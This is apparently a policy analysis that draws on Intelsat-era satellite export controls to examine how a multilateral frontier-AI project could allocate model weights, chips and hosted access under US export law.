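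In October 1970 Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, wrote to the Europeans that the United States would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat made a negative finding. The Europeans understood this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to vote against it. In February 1971 he wrote that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members, so if all of them voted, Europe would have needed 26 supporters under the first rule and 52 under the second. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for the change. Like Britain with the F-35's software, the Europeans had received friendly assurances that left out the most important terms.

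In a package of decisions in late 1971, European governments agreed to pay extra for independence. They would give priority to European rockets that cost no more than 125 per cent of the price of comparable foreign ones. If the United States refused a launch, they would drop this limit and accept the full cost of a European rocket.

Several people close to the Ariane programme thought American policy was decisive. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, argued that governments would never have agreed to Ariane if the United States had sold the two Symphonie launches without special conditions. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* quotes Hubert Curien, who also led the agency, as making the milder claim that Symphonie helped to bring about the decision. Both men had reason to present Ariane as a necessary response to foreign pressure.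 The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives a similarly simple account of American motives, saying that Washington wanted to stop Europe from building competing satellites.

Other historians give more weight to causes within Europe. Venditti (2019), drawing on John Krige and Arturo Russo, points to weak joint institutions, conflicts between national and European interests, and the lack of a common industrial policy before the 1970s. The French government also wanted a rocket for broader reasons of national independence, and its engineers made the project easier to approve by proposing a simple design based on existing knowledge.

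Britain and West Germany are strong evidence that American policy alone does not explain Ariane. They faced the same American launch policy as France, but Britain preferred to buy American launches, and West Germany had lost interest in a European rocket after Europa II failed. They accepted Ariane as part of a bargain in which West Germany got the leading role in Spacelab, a laboratory for the Shuttle, and Britain got a maritime communications satellite.

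Lebeau could still be partly right. The negotiations were close until the end, so even a modest push from American policy might have changed the result. In terms of the earlier formula, the conditions on Symphonie raised both the cost of a European system and the value of independence, and the second effect seems to have been larger for France.

The United States also had reasons unrelated to Intelsat to be cautious about sharing rocket technology. A rocket that can launch a satellite can, with changes, carry a nuclear warhead, and since 1964 American policy had been to avoid helping France's nuclear missile programme. Washington might have restricted rocket technology even if Intelsat had never existed, so the case is an imperfect test of conditional licensing.

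Ariane first flew in 1979, eleven years after NASA's reply about Symphonie, and by the mid-1990s it had most of the world's commercial launch business, which the United States had once controlled. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly in international satellite communications for more than a decade. American conditions probably helped delay competition for several useful years, although Intelsat's early lead and its low-risk offer to members would have discouraged rivals anyway.

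### Military information that Intelsat could not get

MacAskill and Hadshar note that armed forces built their own classified satellite systems, and that ITAR made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about them. The Article 10(f) exception in NSAM 338 would not have solved this, because it lifted only that policy's restrictions, and military data would still have needed a licence.

The restriction did little harm to Intelsat's main purpose. Intelsat could buy civilian satellites from American companies, and it reached global coverage in 1969. An AI project might suffer more from a similar restriction, because civilian and military work can use the same model. If American officials withheld test results showing that the model could help with cyberattacks, the other members could run it without knowing about a serious danger.

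### Satellite makers after 1999

Congress wanted the 1999 Munitions List controls to keep China from getting missile technology, whereas NSAM 338 was meant to bring countries into a joint project. But the 1999 controls still show what happens to a supplier when many of its customers, including friendly ones, start to find it unreliable.

Kan (2003), in *China*, a report for Congress, describes the events behind the change. Chinese rockets carrying satellites made by the American companies Hughes and Loral exploded in January 1995 and February 1996. The second satellite belonged to Intelsat. Insurers wanted outside experts to confirm that China had fixed the problem, and American engineers took part in reviews of the failures. Critics alleged that the reviews also helped China improve its missiles. Loral denied this, saying that Chinese investigators had themselves found the fault, a defective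 solder joint.

China then reported 27 successful space launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002. Useful American help could explain this record, but so could ordinary Chinese progress. Between 2000 and 2003, Lockheed Martin, Loral, and Hughes, together with its new owner Boeing, agreed to pay penalties totalling $65 million over their dealings with China.

The alleged leak came from conversations and reports, and the satellites had been destroyed. In 1998 GAO told Congress that preparing a launch takes months of technical discussion, which carries some risk whichever department issues the licence. Congress still returned all commercial satellites to the Munitions List from 15 March 1999, including those for allied customers, but required less monitoring for launches from NATO countries and other major allies.

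#### Lost orders and "ITAR-free" satellites

Within six years of the change, American manufacturers' share of the world satellite market had fallen by a third, from 61 per cent in 2000 to 41 per cent in 2005, according to industry figures in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008).

Some customers avoided American manufacturers because of ITAR. The Space Review reports that Telesat Canada gave an order to the European company Astrium because it was tired of the approval process. Intelsat, which earlier US export policy had protected, also chose Astrium for a new satellite in 2000 because it feared the effects of ITAR. American companies also declined to bid for some foreign contracts when they expected trouble with licences, such as one for a South Korean satellite with both civilian and military uses.

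European companies began to sell "ITAR-free" satellites, which avoided the see-through rule. That rule could have given the State Department a say over where a customer launched a satellite or to whom the customer later sold it. One person Via Satellite interviewed thought foreign companies would not have developed their own radios and star trackers (sensors that work out which way a spacecraft is pointing) if the United States had been a more open supplier.

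#### How much of the loss was due to ITAR?

Mahon, an American army lawyer, blamed the rules for much of the decline in *The International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2008). He argued that repeated moves between the State and Commerce Departments caused delay and confusion, and that strict controls led even allies to develop competing technology.

The market figures alone cannot show how much of this is right. Manufacturers sell few large satellites, so a few contracts can change their shares considerably. If customers ordered 20 in a year, a shift of four from American to European companies would account for the whole 20-point fall. European manufacturers had also been gaining experience since Symphonie and might have won some of those orders under any export rules. A weak dollar also makes American satellites cheaper abroad, which could hide some of ITAR's effect on their sales.

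Surveys of manufacturers can help, but they may overstate or understate the sales lost to ITAR. Companies may blame regulation for sales they lost on price or quality, and they may not know about customers who never asked them for a bid. A better study would compare similar orders from American and foreign buyers before and after 1999, since ITAR made licensing harder mainly for foreign orders. If American companies lost foreign orders but kept domestic ones, ITAR would be a more likely cause, though foreign governments could produce the same pattern by favouring their own manufacturers.

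The individual contracts are therefore better evidence than the fall in market share. They show that ITAR drove away some important customers, including one in Canada, which has long had an exemption from part of ITAR. Most of the decline may still have had other causes.

#### The partial reversal

When the government returned control of most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department in 2014, it kept the more sensitive spacecraft under ITAR. The State Department dealt separately with help in fitting a satellite to its rocket and analysing a failed launch, the kind of help that had led to the dispute over China. It also removed telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends back about its condition, from the definition of technical data.

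The government later relaxed the see-through rule for certain spacecraft parts. If a manufacturer builds one of these parts into an EAR-controlled satellite before export, the part no longer brings the whole satellite under ITAR. This removes one of the main reasons for buying an ITAR-free satellite.

European satellite makers kept using American technology. In April 2026 the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space called American export restrictions "a risk, not a showstopper" and said it still spent more than $100 million a year in the United States, according to Space Intel Report. European companies seem to have developed alternatives to the parts whose refusal would hurt them most, while buying many others from American suppliers.

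### How AI differs from satellites

For Intelsat, the United States needed other countries' radio frequencies and ground stations, but not their technology. For AI, it depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print them. This makes conditional licensing much riskier to use against those two countries. If the United States withheld a model's weights to push the Netherlands into a project, the Dutch government could delay export licences for ASML's machines, which would hurt both sides. MacAskill and Hadshar expect this dependence to make an agreement more attractive to the United States, but also to slow the negotiations, because allies can hold out for better terms.

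The same dependence would strengthen an AI project that included these suppliers. In 1968 the United States alone could refuse to launch Symphonie, and Europe took eleven years to replace that one service. A project with the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan as members could withhold chips, the machines that make them and many of the materials, so an outsider would have to replace the whole supply chain. If replacing advanced chips took as long, the outsider could fall several generations of models behind.

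Model weights and know-how are much harder to withhold. Europe needed a physical rocket, and its only other supplier could not launch Symphonie in time. A government that can't get an American model today can immediately download a Chinese one with open weights, though it may be less capable. It can also hire engineers who learned their methods at an American laboratory. Withholding general training methods would therefore add little to the cost of building a rival project, but would still give the excluded country a reason to want one.

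Conditions are also easier to enforce when the recipient has to keep coming back to the supplier. Europe needed American approval for each launch, so the United States could enforce its conditions repeatedly. Hosted access to a model is similar, since the provider can refuse the next request. Chips are in between, because they keep working after delivery but their owner eventually needs newer ones. Conditions on model weights are the weakest, because nobody can take the weights back after handing them over.

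A country's use of AI technology is also harder to check than its use of a satellite. A commercial satellite needs customers, ground stations and radio frequencies, so Intelsat's members would soon have noticed if Symphonie had started selling telephone calls. Nobody outside a data centre can easily tell whether its chips are running hospital software or training a rival to the project's model. A promise to use the chips only for "experimental" work would mean little, because a developer can put an experimental model into commercial use without changing the hardware.

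The US government controlled the rockets that Europe wanted, but private companies own most of the AI chips and models. Chipmakers lose revenue when a sale is refused, so they may oppose conditions on sales, as Nvidia did when it attacked the AI Diffusion Rule. A company that ran the joint project might instead favor them. Comsat pressed for stricter launch terms in 1971 because they protected its position in Intelsat. An American AI company in the same role could ask for controls on the project's competitors and present them as a security measure.

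NSAM 338 restricted only a limited set of technologies, and only for a particular use. Proposals to deny all AI trade to countries outside a project would go much further. They would make staying out less attractive, but they would also penalise countries that had no plans to build a rival, and give those countries a reason to build one.

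## Choosing who receives what in a multilateral AI project

Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" (January 2026) proposes that member countries build frontier AI together. Non-members that agreed not to train frontier models would get limited benefits, and members would ban AI-related trade with all other countries. Forethought expects many of the details to be wrong, but they are specific enough to compare with export control law.

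The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to develop its models, and would own the results. Members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

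### How the votes would work

Votes would depend on each country's share of the equity.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 per cent |
| The eight other founders together | 15 per cent |
| Countries "in good standing", meaning those that follow the rules on training | 10 per cent |
| Other governments, companies and individuals, who could buy shares in stages | 23 per cent |

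A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing a model's weights would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), so the four chip-supply countries could block a release by voting together.

The two-thirds vote limits the United States less than it seems to. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent, almost everything the other founders hold. But companies and individuals would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent on sale, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the vote would be

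52 / 77 ≈ 67.5 per cent,

which is just over two-thirds. The only remaining check would be the need for six founders to agree. Forethought includes this condition in its main proposal but leaves it out of the draft treaty, so the smaller founders would have good reason to insist on it.

### What each country could receive today

The table shows what American law allowed in early December 2026, excluding any special order to a particular company. It groups weights and know-how together because the main legal difference is between general-purpose technology and technology under ITAR.

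| Country | Advanced chips | General-purpose weights and know-how | Weights and know-how under ITAR | Hosted access to a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and Britain | No licence needed because of the destination | Not on a control list | Exempt between eligible parties, with exclusions | Normally no licence |
| Canada | Same | Same | Some exemptions, but technical data usually needs an agreement | Same |
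| New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | Same | Same | State Department approval | Same |
| Brazil and Singapore | Licence needed, except for US-headquartered recipients | Same | State Department approval | Same |
| China | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial for the most powerful chips | Not on a control list, but end-use and end-user rules may require a licence | Policy of denial | Normally no licence, but the chip rule may apply to data centres outside the United States |

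The founders are in much the same legal position for a general-purpose model, but their positions differ once ITAR applies. New Zealand shares intelligence with the other Five Eyes countries, but it has no ITAR exemption like theirs. If the project made a version of its model for maintaining military radars, an approved laboratory in Sydney might receive it without a licence, while one in Auckland would have to wait for the State Department to grant one.

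Brazil and Singapore could legally receive the general-purpose weights on nearly the same terms as Germany, so keeping them as outer members would be the project's own choice, at least until BIS put weights back on its list. Forethought's draft promises every member country the ability to buy frontier chips, but a Brazilian ministry that joined would still need an American licence for them. China, which Forethought wants to encourage to join, would have even more trouble getting chips, and could be refused them even if it bought equity and received a share of the profits.

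Outer members would also have little say unless they bought shares. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board. Half of the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing would go to them equally, and the other half by population. If 150 countries qualified and Brazil had 3 per cent of their combined population, its free share would be

5 / 150 + 5 × 0.03 ≈ 0.18 per cent.

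### When a licence overrides a vote

The United States' licensing power would matter even while it held 52 per cent and no vote could pass against it. The official who votes on the project's board would probably not be the one who issues the licence, and a government can change its mind between the two decisions.

Suppose seven founders, including the United States, vote in March to send the weights to a data centre in São Paulo. Brazil pays its share and builds the centre. In May a new Commerce Secretary decides that the site isn't secure and sends the American developer an is-informed letter. The transfer stops, although the vote still stands and no member has broken the project's rules.

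A letter as broad as the June order to Anthropic would stop transfers to the founders too. That order also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. For chips, according to WilmerHale, the November rule gave BIS a new power to tell particular companies that they need a licence to send specified items to certain people or places.

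The United States would also keep its licensing power if it lost its voting majority. Intelsat's members cut the American share of the vote when they replaced their interim agreements, and Forethought wants new arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If these reduced the American share to 30 per cent, the other members could reach a two-thirds majority without the United States, but they would still need its licence to move American technology.

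In effect, a transfer of weights or equipment that needed a major vote would go ahead only if

*V* ≥ 2/3, *F* ≥ 6 and *L*<sub>1</sub> = *L*<sub>2</sub> = … = *L*<sub>*k*</sub> = 1,

where *V* is the share of votes in favour and *F* is the number of founders in favour. Each *L* equals 1 if one of the *k* governments whose law applies allows the transfer, and 0 if it refuses. So the project votes by supermajority, but the governments that control the item have to be unanimous.

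Export controls give some small members much more power than their votes do. If the eight other founders split their 15 per cent equally, the Netherlands would have less than 2 per cent of the votes. Yet if the members voted to expand a chip factory in South Korea, the factory would need lithography machines from ASML, and the Dutch government could refuse the export licence. Japan could do the same with chipmaking equipment on its own control list. These vetoes are narrower than the American one, but the factory would have no other supplier for the Dutch machines.

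The Netherlands might reasonably want to keep its veto. Without it, the Dutch would depend on a voting system that the United States dominates. Forethought lists the threat to withhold lithography machines among the pressures that could bring the United States into the project. A treaty that abolished every national veto would therefore take more from the Dutch than from the Americans, unless it also gave the Dutch more votes.

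The members could reduce the conflict by obtaining the licences before they vote. Each government whose law applied would issue a conditional licence, which the vote would bring into effect. Brazil would then learn of an American objection before it built anything. A government could still revoke its licence later, but no member could vote for a transfer that its own officials had never agreed to license.

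Where a model is trained can also affect whether the EAR applies to its weights. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. If project staff trained a general-purpose model entirely in Rotterdam without controlled American technology, the EAR might not apply to its weights, even if the chips were American. A model trained in Texas would be American from the start. A small founding country might therefore gain more from hosting a complete training run than from hosting a larger number of chips used only to answer users' questions.

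### Weights in nine encrypted parts

Forethought worries that the United States might take over the project once it had AGI. It proposes encrypting the weights, if this is technically feasible, and giving each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres.

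Forethought doesn't name an encryption method, but a standard one called *Shamir's secret sharing* would fit. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, *K*, and choose a random polynomial

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sup>2</sup> + … + *a*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sup>5</sup>,

using arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after a large prime. The first founder would receive *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Any six values are enough to work out the polynomial and recover *K*. Five values reveal nothing about it.

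Under this arrangement, any six founders other than the United States could combine their parts and decrypt the weights, even though all the other founders together could not win a major vote without the United States while it held 52 per cent. The United States might regard the decryption as an illegal release of American technology, but could do little to reverse it.

Export officials would therefore have to think carefully before letting anyone hand out parts of the key. Under the EAR's encryption rule, a properly encrypted copy of the weights could probably be stored in a founder's data centre without counting as an export. A single part of the key is harder to classify, since it is useless alone but six parts together give access. If the United States approved all eight foreign parts, it would in practice give up much of its later veto. The other founders should ask for that approval,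 and for their parts, before they pay for the training run.

Encryption would do less to restrain whoever runs the computers, because chips normally need the decrypted weights to train or run a model. If the American government seized a data centre in Texas while the model was running, it might copy the weights from the machines. Special hardware can make this harder, but the founders would need to trust it, and much of it would probably come from American companies. A kill switch that stops the computers would help only if somebody used it before the weights were copied.

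### Cutting off AI trade

Forethought's trade penalty would apply to countries that trained models above the 10<sup>27</sup> threshold without permission, or that attacked members. Deciding that a country was no longer in good standing would take a two-thirds vote. Members would then have to turn the decision into national law, which some could not do easily.

The United States already has broad powers to restrict exports to a single country, but EU law would make this harder for Germany and the Netherlands. If a French company trained a model above the threshold without permission, the project's rules would call for Germany and the Netherlands to stop AI-related trade with France, but EU law generally forbids members to restrict trade with one another, with narrow exceptions for matters such as public security. Bringing in the whole EU as a member, as the draft treaty allows, would avoid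 this conflict but would require agreement among 27 governments.

Export controls would carry out only half of the penalty, since they govern what leaves a country. Members would need other laws to ban imports of AI products from the offending country. They would also have to decide what counts as AI-related trade. A graphics chip clearly would count. A broad definition would also include a car designed with the help of an AI system, and in a few years it could include most manufactured goods.

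The penalty would be easier to enforce if it covered a short list of items, such as frontier chips, the machines that make them and access to the project's own models. Members already control most of these. A short list would also do less harm to countries whose only offence was training a model the project objected to.

### A small group or a large one

Theft is the main argument for keeping the group small. If each of *n* sites holding usable weights has an independent 3 per cent chance of losing them to a thief in a year, the chance of at least one theft is

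1 − 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>.

That is about 9 per cent for three sites, 24 per cent for nine and 46 per cent for twenty. The 3 per cent is illustrative, and the real risk could be higher. In September 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but not the intelligence service of a major power.

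The calculation depends on the number of sites, though, not the number of members. If thieves needed six of the nine parts of a key, and had the same independent 3 per cent chance of stealing each one, their chance of success would be less than one in ten million, so they would do better to attack a data centre where the model was running. A project with twenty members and three of these data centres could be safer than one with nine members and nine data centres.

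Small groups also negotiate faster. Intelsat's founders agreed on interim terms within two years. According to MacAskill and Hadshar, the later talks, which had to include a much larger membership, began in February 1969 and produced a text only in May 1971. The new agreements took effect almost two years after that. If an AI project took four years to agree on its rules, several generations of models could be superseded in that time.

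The nine founders are a reasonable start on talent, but they leave out India and France. Belfield points to Britain and Canada as sources of AI researchers. Forethought adds that foreign researchers may become reluctant to help build AGI if the United States alone would control it, and that their governments could threaten to ban them from working on American projects. Researchers might be more willing to stay if their countries were members. But membership would not change how ITAR treats them, so a German researcher would still need approval to see military data after Germany joined.

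The best reason to include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany is that they supply equipment. Taiwan is an odd omission, since most of the chips the project would use are made there by TSMC. Forethought would let Taiwan apply only as a non-founding member, to make Chinese participation more likely. That is a large concession for an uncertain benefit, because Taiwan's government could control exports on which the whole project depended but would have no founder's vote on where the chips went. The founders would at least need a separate supply agreement with Taiwan.

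A larger group would be more legitimate. Forethought admits that its list is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries a real say. Belfield compared a private project, a national project and an American-led allied one. He ranked the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. He ranked it second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

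#### Would excluded countries build a rival?

The June order made this more likely in Europe, at least as an ambition. Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that European leaders were united in calling for European frontier models. Researchers were more divided. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

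The difference in resources supports Röttger. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at 5 per cent. It nevertheless concluded that mid-sized powers could feasibly develop competitive models if they pooled their computers, talent and data. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more cautious, arguing that these countries can't match the United States or China in every part of the industry and shouldn't try to become self-sufficient.

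Protecting a sovereign frontier project may be harder than paying for it. Leicht writes in *The Moonshot* that nobody who wants such a project has worked out how to protect it from both American coercion and a backlash among its own voters. The United States could apply that coercion through export controls, by refusing a European rival that trained on American chips the steady supply of new ones it would need.

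Belfield thinks allies shut out of an American project might still have a credible alternative, with Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian talent, and energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He also recognizes that they might not build it, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. The threat doesn't have to be fully credible to be useful in negotiations. Even a failed rival project could take machines and researchers away from the American one for several years.

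These considerations suggest sharing different assets with groups of different sizes. A few well-protected sites should hold usable weights, whatever the total membership. Hosted access could extend to many more countries, because adding users doesn't create new copies of the weights. Chip exports could continue under ordinary licensing, with easier terms for members that police their data centres. Military versions should stay with the countries that can already receive them, so that ITAR doesn't slow down everyone else's work.

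### How much time withholding would buy

Withholding a model works only until the excluded country gets something equally good. It could steal the weights, train its own model or download one that somebody else has published. If these would take *s*, *t* and *d* months, withholding buys

min(*s*, *t*, *d*) months.

The last figure, *d*, is the *open-weight lag*, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

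The lag varies with the task. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the software flaws behind the June order. But other models did too, so that result is weak evidence of how long an outsider would wait for the hardest hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A single average across benchmarks would hide this variation, and the project would care most about the lag in dangerous abilities.

The lag could also grow. The Decoder quotes Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen as saying that Mistral, a French company that has published the weights of many of its models, had "fallen far behind" in two years. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, outsiders might have nothing to download for a long time.

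Slow licensing can use up much of a founder's intended advantage. A founder might wait 120 days for approvals, as in the example of the helicopter model. If outsiders trail by three months, the founder would receive the weights about a month after anyone could download an equivalent. If they trail by twelve months, the founder would still have about eight months to use the weights before outsiders caught up.

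| Open-weight lag | Time bought against outsiders, if they neither steal nor train a model sooner | Founder's advantage after a 120-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | About 2 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | About 8 months |

Even three months might be worth having. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable if AI systems began to improve AI research very quickly. The project could use the time to test a model's hacking abilities and warn software makers about the flaws it finds. Three months would do much less to prevent another country from building a competing industry, which takes years.

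A sensible rule would therefore expire at some point. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a joint project might publish a model's weights once the risks were low enough, perhaps after more capable models had overtaken it. The members of an "Intelsat for AGI" could release a model's weights to outer members when an open-weight model matched it on an agreed set of dangerous tasks. BIS's abandoned control on weights had a similar feature, but it compared models by the amount of computation used to train them. Testing capabilities would be slower but more accurate.

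### Treaties, secrecy agreements and hosted access

A promise between leaders can fail if the law doesn't support it. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec to cooperate on the atomic bomb, and in 1944 they agreed to continue after the war. Few members of Congress knew of these agreements when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which ended most of the sharing. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. Congress amended the Act in 1958, and the two countries then signed an agreement that let them exchange nuclear weapons information again.

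An AI project could avoid that mistake with a treaty and a law to implement it. The law would require the Commerce and State Departments to approve transfers that met the treaty's conditions, and would limit their reasons for refusing. This is the only instrument considered here that could remove the conflict between votes and licences, but it is slow. The United States signed defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007, but they took effect only in 2012 and 2013, after the Senate had approved them and Congress had passed legislation. Companies then made little use of them, which is partly why AUKUS needed a new exemption. A later Congress could also repeal the project's implementing law.

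Agreements on classified information are easier to obtain, and the United States already has them with many allies. They set out how a partner must mark and store secret material, which of its staff may see it and what happens after a leak. But they don't oblige anyone to share and usually don't replace an export licence. Classifying the main model would also exclude researchers who couldn't get a security clearance, including many of the foreign staff at a typical American laboratory. These agreements are better suited to test results about cyberattacks or weapons than to the whole project.

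Hosted access needs the least new law. An outer member could start using the model within days, and there would be no weights on its computers to steal. The disadvantages fall mostly on the user, since the host may be able to see a ministry's questions and can end the service. Hosting also doesn't fully protect the model, because a customer can train a smaller model on large numbers of its answers, a technique called *distillation*. To detect this, the project would have to look even more closely at what members ask.

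| Instrument | What it could do | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with implementing law | Require governments to license transfers that the members have approved | Years of negotiation, and the risk of repeal |
| Agreement on classified information | Set common rules for protecting secret data and test results | No duty to share, and often still a need for export approval |
| Hosted access without weights | Give many countries quick use of the model | The host can stop the service or read the questions |
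| Commercial contract for access | Promise a price, a level of service and compensation | A new export control can override it |

Röttger's idea of tying contracts to investment in data centres would strengthen the last two. If the United States wanted a large data centre in Norway, Norway could ask for guaranteed access to the models that ran there. The US government could still order the company not to serve Norwegians, but the building, power supply and chips would be on Norwegian territory. That would give Norway much more bargaining power than a customer with only a subscription has.

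For a project that had to start quickly, a combination would work better than waiting for a complete treaty. The founders could begin with hosted access for everyone, use existing agreements for the most sensitive test results, and leave usable weights in two or three countries while their legislatures considered a permanent law. The country hosting the model might lose interest in the law once everyone else depended on that country for access, so the other founders should make their later payments conditional on the law passing.

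### Tight control, wide sharing or no joint project

Belfield wants a project among allies that excludes China. He considers an American-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has far more military value than the physics at CERN, the European laboratory often proposed as a model, and the risk of espionage would be very high. He also expects an allied project to have such a clear lead that it could take time to work on safety.

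That lead might not have the effect he hopes for. China, seeing most of the world's advanced chipmakers join a project that excluded it, could respond by racing harder and taking more risks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes another possibility, in which rivals increase their investments in a joint project step by step. The more each side puts in, the less likely it is to be hiding a second project of the same size. The United States could grant export licences in the same steps, first for a small shared data centre and later for better chips. But at each step American officials would have to approve technology for China that they now usually refuse, and China would have to accept that the approvals could stop at any point.

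Others would share more, at least with friendly countries. Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, argues in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* that allies who find American policy unpredictable may develop AI beyond American influence. He proposes tiers of control based on a system's risk and intended use, along with licences agreed in advance for trusted partners. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues more broadly that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

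Hoefer's prediction looks more plausible since the European reaction to the June order. His tiers would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, however, because the same weights can help with medicine and with weapons. Letting a Japanese laboratory examine weights is also very different from publishing them. If the laboratory finds a serious danger, the project can still limit who uses the model, which it can't do once the weights are public.

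Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development into one project would be bad, because it would increase the risk that a few people gain too much power. The 2026 proposal tentatively disagrees, partly because the project's members would limit one another. That view depends heavily on export law. If the American government can stop the other founders from receiving weights that they have paid for, they are more customers than a check on its power. The kill switches and encrypted parts would help only if the United States allowed them to work.

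A more radical alternative is to stop the race instead of sharing its results. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition whose executive council would at first consist of the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, and a technical body would track chips, check how their owners use them and oversee controls on research.

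A ban would avoid most of the licensing problems, because the parties would exchange inspection reports and chip records, not model weights. Inspectors might still see controlled technology, so the United States would need to authorise some of their work. The two vetoes would also do less damage than in a joint project, where nobody gets the new model if members can't agree, because a ban stays as it is when its parties can't agree on a change.

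It would be hard to get both countries to accept and verify such a ban, particularly when each could gain from cheating. An allied project would be easier to start, since the allies already have most of the chips and many of the necessary agreements. But it would not bind China unless China joined or agreed to stop at the project's training threshold. Forethought proposes offering countries profits and hosted access in return. China would have to decide what those benefits were worth, given that American officials could withdraw the access by letter.
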